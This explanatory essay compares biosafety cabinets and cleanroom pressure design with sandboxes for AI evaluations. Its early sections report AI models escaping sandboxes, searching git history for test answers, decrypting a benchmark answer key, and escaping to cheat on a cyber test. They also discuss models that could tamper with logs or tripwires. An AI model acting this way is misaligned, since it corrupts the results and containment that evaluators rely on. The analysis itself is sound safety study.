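# Keeping an AI system in and interference out: whether one sandbox can protect both the world and the evaluation

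## The two directions of protection and what they mean for an AI evaluation

An enclosure around something dangerous can stop its contents from harming what is outside, and it can also stop outside influences from spoiling the contents. Some enclosures do only one. A clean bench, a laboratory worktop under a stream of filtered air, keeps contamination off the work. But HHS, the US health department, warns that the bench blows its air towards the worker, so it may expose anyone handling an infectious culture to that culture. For such work, laboratories use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure whose common types protect in both directions.

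Biologists distinguish three kinds of protection. Personnel protection keeps hazardous material away from the people working with it. Environmental protection keeps the material from escaping from the enclosure into the room or the outside world. Product protection keeps the material inside free of contamination from the room and the worker.

Companies and governments now test AI models inside software sandboxes, which need to keep the model in and interference out. The more familiar worry is that a model with dangerous skills will escape and reach real computers. But people also use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so interference that spoils a result can do harm even if the model never leaves the sandbox.

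### What an evaluation is, and why it needs an enclosure

An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves by giving it a task and recording the outcome. Some of the abilities evaluators look for could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators should find these before release, while the developer can still add protections or hold the model back. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous abilities during training, and to pausing before a model's abilities outpaced the security measures in place.

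Developers normally release a model with safeguards, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) defines as measures that prevent misuse. One example is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals make it harder to measure a model's ability, because when a model declines to write an attack, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have written one. That ability matters if someone later steals the model or finds a way round the refusal.

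Evaluators therefore often weaken the model's safeguards or switch them off. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, covers such tests and cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards to manage the risk. Once evaluators remove the restraint a model learned in training, the sandbox has to make up for it.

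A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits what a program or model inside it can reach. For example, it might let the model run commands and edit files on only one simulated computer. Its network boundary is the set of rules that determines whether the model can contact no other computers, a few named ones, or the whole internet. Technology firms have kept their sandboxes isolated for a generation, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). By August 2026, after models from at least three firms had reached the open internet and breached real victims, specialists were debating whether to connect sandboxes to the internet deliberately to learn what the models can do in the real world.

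UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, holds that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes. It has described accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary concern with agents (models that act through tools), but it also increasingly runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape its sandbox.

An evaluation also needs a scorer, the program or model that decides whether a run passed. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The scorer can simply compare the text the model submits with the correct text. The model then passes whether it broke into the target or found the answer in a file.

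### From the cabinet to the sandbox

The parts of a laboratory cabinet correspond to the parts of an AI evaluation as follows.

| In the cabinet | In the evaluation | What goes wrong when protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material | The model | |
| Personnel | The evaluators and their systems | The model damages or takes over the machines of the people testing it |
| Environment | Everyone else | The model reaches the systems of people who have no part in the test |
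| Product | The evaluation result | The result no longer measures what it claims to |

A containment breach occurs when the model affects systems or people outside the permitted boundary. Evaluation corruption occurs when something changes the test, the run or the record, so that the result is no longer meaningful. Cross-contamination, in which one item in an enclosure contaminates another, can also occur between evaluation runs when one run leaves an answer in storage that a later run can read.

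The comparison with a cabinet fits less well when it comes to the product. In a cabinet, the hazard and the product are often the same culture. A dish of virus could make the worker ill, and it is also what the worker is trying to keep pure, so a barrier around the dish protects both the worker and the culture. In an AI evaluation, the hazard is the model and the product is a measurement of the model. That measurement depends on the task, the tools, the scorer and the log of the run. Some of these may sit on machines well away from the model, so a barrier around the model may leave them exposed.

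A model can also plan. *Securing autonomous agents* (2026), an article by the security vendor Delinea, points out that an AI agent can adapt to a control it knows about, whereas a virus does not change its behaviour in response to containment. Worse for the evaluator, the model can spoil the measurement without any outside interference. Anthropic's engineers have seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's git history (the record of past changes to its code) for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude recognised the benchmark it was taking, a published set of test tasks, and used this knowledge to decrypt the answer key.

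These cases differ in which protection failed. Leaving the sandbox is a containment breach. Reading a git history inside the sandbox doesn't breach containment, but the score from that run no longer measures coding skill. Both failures can also come from a single act. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox in order to cheat on a cyber test, which is unlike anything a virus does in a cabinet.

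Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had described the general problem nearly a decade earlier in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They expected that an unsafe AI of human-level ability would have reason both to hack computers on the internet and to falsify tests so that researchers would think it safe. Their argument rested on the thesis that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and resources. The Claude cases don't require such a drive, because a model that aims only to complete its task already has a reason to look for the answers.

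Babcock and colleagues also wrote that disconnecting the test machine from the internet does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring systems. A disconnected model cannot attack a stranger's computer, but it may still be able to overwrite the log of its own run if the log is stored where the model can write. They therefore wanted boundaries inside the enclosure as well as around it. Internal boundaries could keep the AI from disabling its tripwires, the monitors that shut it down when they detect an anomaly, and from learning which tripwires existed.

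Strong containment limits what researchers can learn. The most severe measures that Babcock and colleagues listed include restricting the AI's output to a small number of yes/no answers, which leaves it little room to manipulate anyone. But researchers couldn't watch a model work through a long hacking task if they saw only those answers. Restricting what goes into the enclosure involves the same trade-off. Withholding information about people makes it harder for an AI to manipulate its keepers, but researchers who want to teach it human preferences have to supply some of that information.

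### How much a sandboxed test can prove

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, bring both directions into one framework. They work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and much of their paper concerns robots and industrial plants, though the definitions also cover software agents. For them a sandbox is a bounded, instrumented experiment. Walls alone are not enough, because the experiment must also produce evidence that someone can review. They write the sandbox as a list of eight components:

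*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

In a hacking test, *U* is the model, *E* is the simulated network it attacks, and *B* is the boundary. *C* is everything the experimenter can vary, such as the tasks and any deliberately injected faults. *M* is the monitors, and *I* is the means of intervening, such as a switch that stops the run. *A* is the preserved record, and *R* is the risk that remains.

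Singh and colleagues describe two ways a sandbox can fail. In a containment breach, an attack gets through the boundary or disables the means of intervening, and harm reaches the outside. In what they call evidentiary corruption, something alters the environment, tasks, monitors or record, so the evidence appears to support more than it should. Either failure can happen without the other. A perfectly isolated experiment can still leave a selectively edited record, and a connection that records events faithfully can still carry a harmful command out.

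Besides the model itself, the ten threat classes include outside attackers, suppliers of poisoned software components, and insiders who alter logs or report selectively. A customer on shared hardware can contaminate the results of another customer's test, which is cross-contamination in the laboratory sense.

The most useful part of the framework is a rule for how much a test licenses anyone to conclude. Singh and colleagues grade the evidence from a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, among them containment, reproducibility and observability (whether the monitors captured what matters). Each grade is Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, and evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. A reviewer then takes a claim *D* and picks out Rel(*D*), the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for *D*. If *e*(*d*) is the grade on dimension *d*, the support for the claim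 is at most

*L*(*D*) = the lowest *e*(*d*) among all *d* in Rel(*D*).

So a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence. Extra work on any other dimension leaves the cap where it was.

One worked example concerns agents tested with sandboxed tools. WebArena gives an agent self-hosted web applications to operate, and ToolSandbox gives it software tools that keep track of their state from one step to the next. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there, and someone concludes that it is safe to use on real accounts. Observability and reproducibility can be Strong if the tasks are fixed at one version and every step is recorded. If the tests left out indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads), the evidence on attacks is Weak. If they omitted irreversible actions, the evidence on whether consequences in the sandbox match those on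 real accounts is also Weak. There is no evidence that the permission controls would hold around a real account, so containment is Absent. The claim gets no support because its lowest grade is Absent.

If the evaluators add a thorough set of prompt-injection attacks and raise that grade to Strong, the cap is still Absent. If they also show that the permission controls hold on real accounts, the cap rises only to Weak, because the evidence on consequences is still Weak. The easier fix is to make a narrower claim, such as "The agent completes these tasks with the tools the sandbox gave it." This claim doesn't cover real accounts, so the missing containment evidence no longer affects the cap.

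The sandbox in this example may have worked perfectly as a barrier, but that is part of the difficulty. When the agent has no real account to damage, evaluators cannot learn whether the controls around a real account would hold.

The rule also gives a precise meaning to false assurance, which corruption produces only by raising the apparent minimum grade. In the example, forging the reproducibility record would not do this, since reproducibility was not the lowest grade. Inventing evidence of containment on real accounts would raise the apparent grade from Absent to Weak, but raising it further would also require falsifying the other two weak grades. This definition is narrower than product protection. Interference that ruins a sound run, so that evaluators discard a true result, creates no false assurance, but it is still a failure of product protection, just as a biologist would count a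 ruined culture as lost.

Singh and colleagues assigned the grades by qualitative judgement and report no new experiments. They say that the cap is not a probability of safety, and that Strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. The result also depends heavily on the choice of Rel(*D*), since leaving out an awkward dimension gives a better result. The framework forbids this, but only a careful reviewer can enforce the ban.

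Even so, the rule clarifies how the two protections relate. The claim that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network requires an accurate record of the test. It may not require perfect containment during the test, since a model that escapes after an honest attempt has still made one. But if the answers get in through the same hole, the result is invalid.

### Earlier comparisons with biosafety

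People have borrowed from biosafety for AI before, mostly to describe harm moving outwards. The AI safety levels in Anthropic's 2023 policy are "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and set stricter precautions for greater hazards. Such levels grade how dangerous the contents are, not which way the protection runs. The policy's "containment risks" include both theft and escape of a model, and in either case the harm occurs outside. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, from February of that year, as a comprehensive rewrite, and version 3.3 followed in May.

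A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, applies the US biosafety manual's containment principle, which is meant to protect staff, the public and the environment, to AI laboratories. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a string of virus leaks to mock an industry that regulates itself. The satire does not address corrupted test results.

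Delinea's article comes closest to the comparison with a cabinet. It calls the sandbox around a working agent "a biosafety cabinet for the agent's process", and treats the controls between the agent and a company's wider systems as the equivalent of the sealed laboratory room. The article says the analogy breaks down partly because incoming instructions can compromise an agent before it acts, whereas biocontainment is almost entirely about stopping a pathogen from getting out. That fairly describes biosafety levels and sealed rooms, but it overlooks product protection, which most biosafety cabinets provide along with protection for workers and the environment.

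## The biosafety cabinet: how one airflow protects both the worker and the work

Most biosafety cabinets have an open front so that the worker can reach in, with moving air as the barrier across the opening. The direction of the airflow and the location of the filters determine what the cabinet protects. *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards*, in the sixth edition of the US government's biosafety manual (BMBL), describes the airflow in each design.

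All the designs use HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filters, typically pleated sheets of fine glass fibre. The filters in most cabinets remove at least 99.99% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, the size that gets through most easily. CDC and NIH's *Primary Containment for Biohazards* (2007), an earlier guide from two US health agencies, gave a minimum of 99.97%, which allows through three particles in 10,000 rather than one. The filters remove larger and smaller particles, including bacterial spores and viruses, even more efficiently, but they don't stop gases or vapours.

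### The path of the air in four devices

In a horizontal clean bench, a fan blows air through a HEPA filter at the back and across the work surface towards the worker. This helps keep dust and microbes from the room away from the work, which suits tasks such as assembling sterile equipment or electronics. In a vertical clean bench, the air comes down from above, but it usually leaves under the front window and still reaches the worker. BMBL rules out both kinds for potentially infectious material.

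A Class I cabinet reverses the flow, drawing room air in through the front opening at 75 feet per minute (0.38 metres per second) or more, then across the work and out through a HEPA filter. The inward stream carries aerosols (fine airborne droplets and particles) away from the worker, and the filter protects the surroundings. The work gets no protection, because the air passing over it is unfiltered room air. Laboratories use these cabinets where the work doesn't need protection, for example to empty animal cages or enclose a centrifuge.

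The size of the opening matters too. A glove panel, which is a front panel with holes for the arms, narrows the opening and speeds up the inward air. Barbeito and Taylor (1968), in *Containment of microbial aerosols in a microbiological safety cabinet*, released microbes inside a cabinet under various conditions and found that, when the glove panel was off, enough could escape to infect a person.

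Class II cabinets met a need that arose when researchers began growing viruses in cell cultures, where the product is itself the hazard. In the early 1960s, engineers showed that laminar flow, in which air moves at a steady speed along parallel lines, reduces turbulence and carries particles along a predictable path. The Class II design combines a downward laminar flow with the inward flow of a Class I cabinet.

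According to HHS, most biosafety cabinets in the United States are Class II Type A2. A fan draws room air in at the front at a speed of at least 100 feet per minute (0.51 metres per second). This air goes straight down through a grille along the front edge of the work surface, so it doesn't cross the work. Filtered air flows down over the work from the top of the cabinet and splits two to six inches above the surface. Part of it flows to the front grille and the rest to a grille at the back, and both streams carry away aerosols from the work.

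The fan then pushes the mixture of room air and used cabinet air into a space between two HEPA filters. About 70% goes down through the supply filter and over the work again, and the other 30% leaves through the exhaust filter. Both protections depend on the front grille, which catches room air before it reaches the work and cabinet air before it reaches the worker.

The other Class II types differ mainly in how much air they recirculate. This matters for work with toxic chemicals, because the filters don't stop vapours and a recirculating cabinet sends them back over the work. BMBL gives these figures:

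| Cabinet | Minimum inward air speed (feet per minute) | Share of air recirculated over the work | Where the filtered exhaust goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 75 | None | Room or outdoors |
| Class II, Type A1 | 75 | About 70% | Room or outdoors |
| Class II, Type A2 | 100 | About 70% | Room or outdoors |
| Class II, Type B1 | 100 | About 30% | Outdoors |
| Class II, Type B2 | 100 | None | Outdoors |
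| Class II, Type C1 | 100 | About 30% | Room or outdoors |
| Class III | No opening | None | Outdoors |

A Type B2 cabinet can discard up to 1,200 cubic feet of heated or cooled room air per minute, which makes it expensive to run. It also depends on the building's exhaust fan. If that fan fails while the cabinet's supply fan keeps running, air flows from the work area into the laboratory. The cabinet then works much like a clean bench: filtered air still protects the work, but the worker breathes what comes off it. Cabinets built since the early 1980s have an interlock that stops the supply fan when the exhaust is too weak.

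A Class III cabinet is closed at the front. The worker looks through a window that doesn't open and handles the material with long rubber gloves sealed to ports. Supply and exhaust air both pass through HEPA filters, and the exhaust must then pass through a second filter or an incinerator. Materials enter and leave through a tank of disinfectant or a two-door chamber that staff can decontaminate between uses. BMBL allows a leak of at most a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre per second in a test with pressurised gas.

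An exhaust fan outside the cabinet keeps the pressure inside below that of the room, so if a glove tears, air flows in and the hazard stays inside. But this air is unfiltered and may contaminate the work. Even with a sealed box, the designer has to decide which protection should survive a leak. This cabinet is designed to preserve containment, while some isolators for sterile products need higher pressure inside than outside to protect the product.

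Pressure can also limit cross-contamination. *A Review of Filovirus Work and Facilities* describes eight Class III cabinets at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, that connect to a shared enclosed passage. The passage has a lower pressure than the cabinets, so air tends to flow into it from each cabinet, and anything in one cabinet is less likely to reach another. This lets the laboratory work with several pathogens at once.

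### Three tests with bacterial spores

In a Class II cabinet, the inflow and the downflow have to balance. If the inflow is too strong for the downflow, some room air gets past the front grille and reaches the work. If the downflow is too strong, some of the air that has passed over the work misses the grille and spills out at the worker. Speeding up only one of them can therefore make the cabinet less protective.

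NSF/ANSI 49, the American standard for Class II cabinets, has separate tests for personnel protection, product protection and cross-contamination, all using spores of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The 2016 *Microbiological Test Report* from the Baker Company, a cabinet manufacturer, gives the procedure for the personnel and product tests. The company was testing a Type A2 cabinet with a cell sorter, a bulky laboratory instrument, installed inside.

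The personnel test releases spores inside the cabinet and counts them outside. A nebuliser, which turns liquid into a fine mist, stands 4 inches behind the front window and sprays 14 inches above the work surface. A steel cylinder 2.5 inches across extends out through the opening to disturb the air, much as an arm would. The standard requires 6.5 minutes of spraying in a 30-minute test.

The test counts colony-forming units, here spores that grow into visible colonies. Six samplers that draw air into liquid may collect no more than 10 in total. Samplers that draw air through a slit onto agar plates may collect no more than 5 in total. A control plate under the cylinder must collect more than 300, which confirms that the spray worked.

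For the product test, the nebuliser stands outside the cabinet, 4 inches in front of the window and level with the top of the opening. The standard calls for 5 minutes of spraying. Open agar dishes on the work surface behind the front grille may collect no more than 5 colonies in total, and the control plate must again exceed 300.

The personnel test is much harsher than the product test, although their limits look alike. In the Baker Company's runs, the personnel test used a liquid with 800 million spores per millilitre, while the product test used one with 8 million.

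The cross-contamination test checks for spores that travel from one place to another inside the cabinet. BMBL states that Class II cabinets are designed so that the downflow captures spores sprayed sideways within 14 inches. It advises workers to keep clean materials at least 12 inches from anything that produces aerosols, but a little more room seems sensible, since the spores may travel up to 14. NuAire, another cabinet manufacturer, points out that the test covers only the side walls of the work area. A worker may not learn much from a pass about whether spores would travel between two dishes in the middle.

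A cabinet that passes one test can fail another. The Baker Company ran the personnel test, which checks whether spores get out, and the product test, which checks whether they get in. Both were run with a downflow of 27 feet per minute and an inflow of 82. The samplers outside the cabinet collected 2 colonies, well within the limit, but the dishes inside collected 9, which fails the product test. Even if the cabinet had passed both tests, its protection against cross-contamination would have been unmeasured, because the company doesn't run that test when a large instrument fills the work area and leaves no room for it.

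### How far the airflow can drift

A cabinet's airflow varies as filters clog, the mains voltage drops and the pressure in the room changes. The Baker Company's *Why Testing Biosafety Cabinets is Important* uses the term "performance envelope" for the range of airflow settings in which a cabinet passes both the personnel and the product test. NSF/ANSI 49 requires the cabinet to pass at its normal setting and at 10 feet per minute above and below it.

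The normal setting of the cabinet with the cell sorter was a downflow of 50 feet per minute and an inflow of 105. It passed the personnel test at all nine settings tried, and the product test at eight of eleven. These seven product results show where the failures began:

| Downflow (feet per minute) | Inflow (feet per minute) | Colonies on the work surface (limit 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 110 | 1 | Pass |
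| 35 | 120 | 3 | Pass |
| 32 | 127 | 36 | Fail |
| 44 | 85 | 3 | Pass |
| 43 | 80 | 13 | Fail |
| 34 | 88 | 4 | Pass |
| 27 | 82 | 9 | Fail |

The worst failure fits the idea that a strong inflow overpowers a weak downflow. A change of only a few feet per minute in each stream raised the count from 3 to 36. The failure at 43 and 80 fits less well, because the inflow there was the weakest. Perhaps protecting the work requires a certain amount of inflow as well as downflow, or perhaps the count was partly chance, since the table reports a single run at each setting.

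The failures at low airflow also depend on how long the test lasts. The Baker Company sprayed for 15 minutes in the product test, three times as long as the standard requires. If the count rises in proportion to spraying time, the counts of 9 and 13 would have been about 3 and 4 in a standard test, and both would have passed. The count of 36 would have been 12, which is still clearly a failure.

The cabinet contained the spores even with a downflow of 76 feet per minute and an inflow of only 82, so these results don't show how much downflow it takes to push spores out at the worker. It came closest to failing the personnel test with a downflow of 55 and an inflow of 85, when the slit samplers collected 5 colonies, which is the limit.

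NuAire argues that a manufacturer can lower the downflow without compromising personnel or product protection, provided the inflow stays high enough, typically 100 feet per minute. It says the lower downflow may let more air move sideways, which raises the risk of cross-contamination. But a high inflow doesn't always protect the product, since the cell sorter cabinet had its worst product failure at an inflow of 127 feet per minute. NuAire's argument is safer if limited to cabinet models that have passed the product test at the lower downflow.

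The range also varies between cabinets. The Baker Company's *Microbiological Testing Report* (2013) covers a cabinet with the same normal setting but a different instrument inside. This cabinet passed the product test with 1 colony at a downflow of 28 and an inflow of 87, close to a setting at which the other cabinet failed. It passed every personnel and product test under the American standard, so the edge of its range lies beyond the settings tried.

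Its front opening was 8 inches high, compared with 10 inches for the other cabinet. The Baker Company's *BSC Mythbusters* lists a lower opening among the things that widen the range, while wider cabinets and large instruments narrow it. The two cabinets differed in other ways too, so the height of the opening may not account for the whole difference in their ranges.

So a single airflow can protect both the worker and the work, with some margin for drift. That margin depends on the cabinet model and what is inside the cabinet, and a laboratory that adds a new machine can't assume earlier test results still apply. BMBL calls for a new check with visible smoke while the machine is running.

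### What defeats a sound cabinet

BMBL calls the air curtain at the front "quite fragile" and puts its speed at about one mile per hour. People normally walk at two or three times that speed, so someone passing close to the cabinet can disrupt the curtain. Open windows, doors, fans and nearby equipment that moves air can also disrupt it. The best place for a cabinet is at the back of the laboratory, away from the entrance.

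Workers also break up the curtain when they sweep their arms quickly in and out, which may let material out and contamination in. They should move their arms slowly and straight through the opening, then wait about a minute for the air to settle before starting. They should also put everything they need inside beforehand, including the waste bag, because a bag taped to the outside makes them reach in and out each time they discard something.

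Blocking the front grille can spoil the work without the worker noticing. If the worker's forearms rest on the grille, room air that should go down through the slots may flow directly into the work area. Notes, wrappers and paper towels can also block it. Workers can prevent this by keeping the grille clear, raising their arms slightly, perhaps on elbow rests, and working at least four inches behind it.

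Microbiologists working on an open bench traditionally pass the neck of a flask through a flame, and the rising warm air keeps microbes from falling in. Doing this in a cabinet can do harm, because the air there is already nearly free of microbes and the flame only disturbs the downflow.

Parks, Hookway and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors*, measured what such disturbances do to the worker's protection. They tested two Class II cabinets, a Class I cabinet and a simple workstation based on the Class I design. Inside each they released a mist of potassium iodide, and they drew air through filters just outside the opening. Chemical treatment turned each escaped droplet on the filters into a dark spot. From the number of spots, *n*, they calculated an operator protection factor:

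OPF = 6,200,000 / *n*

The British standard requires at least 100,000, which allows at most 62 spots. When an artificial arm was the only disturbance, all four devices passed at inflows of 0.41 metres per second (about 81 feet per minute) or more.

Then a person walked past eight times, about 90 centimetres from the front. One Class II cabinet passed at every inflow tried, while the other failed at every inflow, including its normal one. The results were the same when someone repeatedly opened and closed a fridge door beside the cabinet, and when a desk fan ran on low five metres away.

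Independent testers had certified both designs, and both cabinets had the airflow that the European standard requires. The one that failed had the faster normal inflow, 0.78 metres per second against 0.45. When a worker did a series of dilutions in it without the other disturbances, it passed at inflows down to 0.41, so ordinary careful work reduced the cabinet's protection less than the passer-by or the fan did.

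A formula in *Microbial Aerosols Generated from Standard Microbiological Laboratory Procedures* gives an idea of what a lower protection factor means for the worker:

*D* = *AC* × *t* × *BR* / *PF*

*D* is the dose the worker inhales, *AC* the concentration of microbes in the air, *t* the time, *BR* the breathing rate and *PF* the protection factor. Mixing samples with a pipette for ten minutes can produce about 190 colony-forming units per cubic metre. At a breathing rate of 0.015 cubic metres a minute, a worker at an open bench inhales about 29 colony-forming units in that time. A protection factor of 100,000 cuts the dose to 0.00029.

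In the fan test, the weaker Class II cabinet had a protection factor below 1,000 at its slower inflows. At a factor of 1,000, the dose would be 0.029, which is a hundred times the dose with a sound cabinet but still far less than on the bench. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many microbes it takes to cause an infection.

The Class I cabinet was more predictable, with protection under disturbance declining steadily as inflow fell. Parks and colleagues therefore suggest Class I cabinets for laboratories that cannot get regular certification, since staff can check the one airflow with a simple meter. These laboratories would lose product protection. But the best performer in the study was a Class II cabinet, so protecting the work does not have to weaken containment, though it does make the design harder to get right. The study measured only what got out, so it is unknown how much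 room air the same disturbances carried in.

The worker can contaminate the work as well as be harmed by it. Esco Lifesciences' *How to Work Safely in a Laminar Flow Cabinet* estimates that a person sitting still can shed up to 100,000 particles a minute, and more when moving. In a Class II cabinet, the inflow and the front grille keep many of these off the work, but they can't remove what the worker carries in on a sleeve or the outside of a bottle. BMBL therefore tells workers to wipe everything with disinfectant before it goes in, which keeps mould spores out of the cultures. It also recommends gloves and a buttoned coat, preferably with close-fitting cuffs, mainly to protect the worker.

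The worker can also carry contamination from one sample to another inside the cabinet. Clean cultures usually go on one side, the work in the middle and waste on the other, so that dirty items don't pass over clean ones. Manufacturers verify cabinets for one person at a time, and a laboratory that wants two people to share one should first assess the risks to both the people and the product.

### Certification after installation

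A new model must pass the spore tests before NSF, the standards organisation, certifies it. The Baker Company's *Introduction to Biological Safety Cabinets* says that NSF repeats its tests every five years. NSF's *Product and Service Listings* gives an inflow and a downflow speed for each certified model. Someone checking a cabinet in a working laboratory can compare its airflow with these speeds instead of releasing spores there.

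That check is field certification, in which a certifier measures the inflow and downflow, looks for leaks in the filters and uses smoke to see which way the air moves. According to Bioprocess Online's *Controlling Airflow In Class II Biosafety Cabinets*, the 2009 version of NSF/ANSI 49 required a cabinet to keep its airflow within 5 feet per minute of the intended speed. The cabinet model must pass the spore tests at 10 feet per minute either side of its normal setting, so a cabinet within this tolerance should have some margin.

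The reasoning holds only if the laboratory cabinet behaves like the one in the spore tests. The weaker Class II cabinet in the British study had the right airflow and still failed when someone walked past. Certification can't guarantee protection in a room with more draughts than the test room.

BMBL calls for certification when a laboratory installs a cabinet and at least once a year after that. A cabinet also needs certification after an internal repair, a filter change or a move, since moving it can break the seals around its filters. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* notes that yearly checks are the norm but that there is little evidence on the best interval.

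There is better evidence that cabinets in use often fail performance tests. *Performance evaluation of biological safety cabinets* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,803 test records from 360 Class II cabinets in Beijing hospitals. Only 70.4% of the records met every requirement. Some failures were for noise or poor lighting, but 16% of the records failed on inflow, 21% on downflow and 12% on filter leaks. Cabinets less than five years old were much more likely to pass by a wide margin. The paper also cites earlier work in Thailand, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam that found pass rates between 30% and 50%.

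A cabinet can fail its inflow measurement and still protect the worker. The Chinese minimum is 0.50 metres per second, and all four devices in the British study protected the worker at 0.41 when nobody disturbed the air. But a cabinet below the minimum has less margin when someone opens a door.

All 1,803 records passed the smoke test, but that may reflect the test's limits. *The Development and Implementation of Airflow Visualization Studies*, on hospital clean-air cabinets, warns that interpreting smoke can be subjective and that lighting and camera position affect what an observer sees. Every record also passed the test for clean air over the work, including all those that failed on inflow. A laboratory that took clean air inside the cabinet as proof that the worker was safe would have missed all of those failures.

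## Cancer drugs and samples from space: when the two protections need opposite pressures

A Class II cabinet protects in both directions because its air keeps moving past an open front. Closed rooms and sealed boxes, like the Class III cabinet, depend more on pressure. Low pressure inside keeps hazards from escaping but draws dirt in, and high pressure does the reverse.

*Mission Impossible*, an article on cleanroom pressure from the ventilation-testing association NEBB, points out that any room is at a higher pressure than some space and a lower pressure than another. Designers can use this by putting a third space between the inside and the outside and keeping it at a higher pressure than both. Air then leaks out of the middle space in both directions. If that air is clean, the leaks carry neither dirt in nor hazards out. US pharmacies that prepare cancer drugs use this arrangement, and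 engineers have proposed it for rocks from Mars.

### Pharmacy staff and cancer drugs

Hospital pharmacies dilute and mix many cancer drugs before a nurse injects them. A drug that goes into a vein has to be sterile. Many cancer drugs can also damage the DNA of healthy people who absorb them, so the pharmacist needs protection from the drug. A horizontal clean bench protects only the drug, because it blows air towards the pharmacist.

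Nguyen (1982), in *Exposure of Pharmacy Personnel to Antineoplastic Drugs*, tested staff members' urine for signs that the drugs were getting into their bodies. The test used strains of *Salmonella* bacteria that can't grow without an added nutrient. Certain mutations restore the ability to grow, so extra colonies mean the urine contains something that causes mutations.

Six people in the study mixed cancer drugs in open-fronted horizontal hoods. Three pharmacy administrators who had no contact with the drugs served as a comparison. Nguyen collected all their urine in 24-hour batches for eight days, starting at 7 p.m. on a Sunday after they had been off duty for the weekend.

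The administrators showed no detectable increase in mutagenic activity, but in all six people who mixed drugs it had doubled by the fourth day. It peaked on days five and six at 2.7 to 24 times the normal level, fell on day seven and was back to normal on day eight. Days five and six ran from Thursday evening to Saturday evening. If the staff worked Monday to Friday, the exposure built up over the working week and cleared at the weekend.

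Four of the six then mixed comparable amounts in a closed-fronted hood with vertical airflow. This time their urine showed no increase over the eight days.

The groups were tiny, but the result is hard to dismiss because the rise in mutagenic activity vanished in the second stage, when the same people changed hoods. Smoking, for example, also raises mutagenic activity in urine, but it can't easily explain that change. The new hood had a different front and different airflow, so the study can't separate their effects. It also shows only that something mutagenic reached the staff, not that it made anyone ill. Other studies found no difference between hospital staff who used vertical cabinets and colleagues who didn't handle the drugs.

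The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, now has separate chapters for sterile preparation (USP 797) and hazardous drugs (USP 800). In its FAQ on USP 800, USP (2020) estimates that about 8 million US healthcare workers may encounter hazardous drugs each year. USP 800 itself, *Hazardous Drugs* (2020), bans clean benches for preparing cancer drugs. For some other hazardous drugs, a pharmacy may still use one if it assesses the risk and finds another way to protect the worker.

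### Three nested spaces

Under USP 800, a pharmacist prepares sterile cancer drugs in a Class II cabinet or a suitable isolator that vents outdoors. The cabinet stands in a drug room kept at lower pressure than the adjacent rooms to contain any drug that escapes it. Staff enter through an ante-room at higher pressure than the ordinary parts of the building.

The drug room has an ante-room because its lower pressure draws air in, and that air must be clean. In an ordinary sterile pharmacy, the preparation room has the higher pressure, so air flows out of it and the ante-room can be somewhat dirtier. AIHA's *Anteroom Ventilation Design for Pharmacies Compounding Hazardous Drugs* gives the limits for an ante-room of cleanliness class ISO 8 as 3,520,000 particles of half a micrometre or larger, and 100 colony-forming units, per cubic metre. When the inner room has the lower pressure, air flows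 from the ante-room towards the drugs, so USP 800 requires the cleaner ISO 7, which allows a tenth as many particles.

Pharmacies measure these pressures in inches of water column, the height of water that the pressure difference could hold up. One hundredth of an inch is 2.5 pascals, or about a forty-thousandth of normal air pressure.

| Space | Required pressure | Air cleanliness | Minimum air changes per hour |
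|---|---|---|---|
| Ante-room | At least 0.02 inches (5 pascals) above adjacent ordinary areas | ISO 7 | 30 |
| Drug room | 0.01 to 0.03 inches (2.5 to 7.5 pascals) below all adjacent areas | ISO 7 | 30 |
| Cabinet or isolator inside the drug room | Depends on the device | ISO 5 | Depends on the device |

Keeping the drug in and dirt out takes both the drug room and the ante-room. Air flows from the ante-room into the drug room, against any escaping drug, and out into the corridor, against incoming dirt.

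The figures can leave very little room for error. Suppose the drug room shares walls with both the ante-room and an ordinary corridor, and that USP's "all adjacent areas" includes both. Set the corridor's pressure at zero and call the ante-room's pressure *a* and the drug room's *d*, all in inches of water. The rules then require:

*a* ≥ 0.02

−0.03 ≤ *d* ≤ −0.01

*a* − 0.03 ≤ *d* ≤ *a* − 0.01

Since *a* is at least 0.02, the last line requires *d* to be at least −0.01, and the second line requires it to be at most −0.01. The only solution is an ante-room at exactly 0.02 and a drug room at exactly −0.01, which no real ventilation system could hold. A designer can avoid this by surrounding the drug room with spaces other than the corridor.

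The difficulty comes from the upper limit on the drug room's suction. According to the Baker Company's *USP 800 Engineering Controls Q&A*, the older USP 797 had no such limit. But some limit makes sense for protecting the product, because stronger suction draws more air through gaps in the walls and ceiling, including gaps that lead to dirty spaces.

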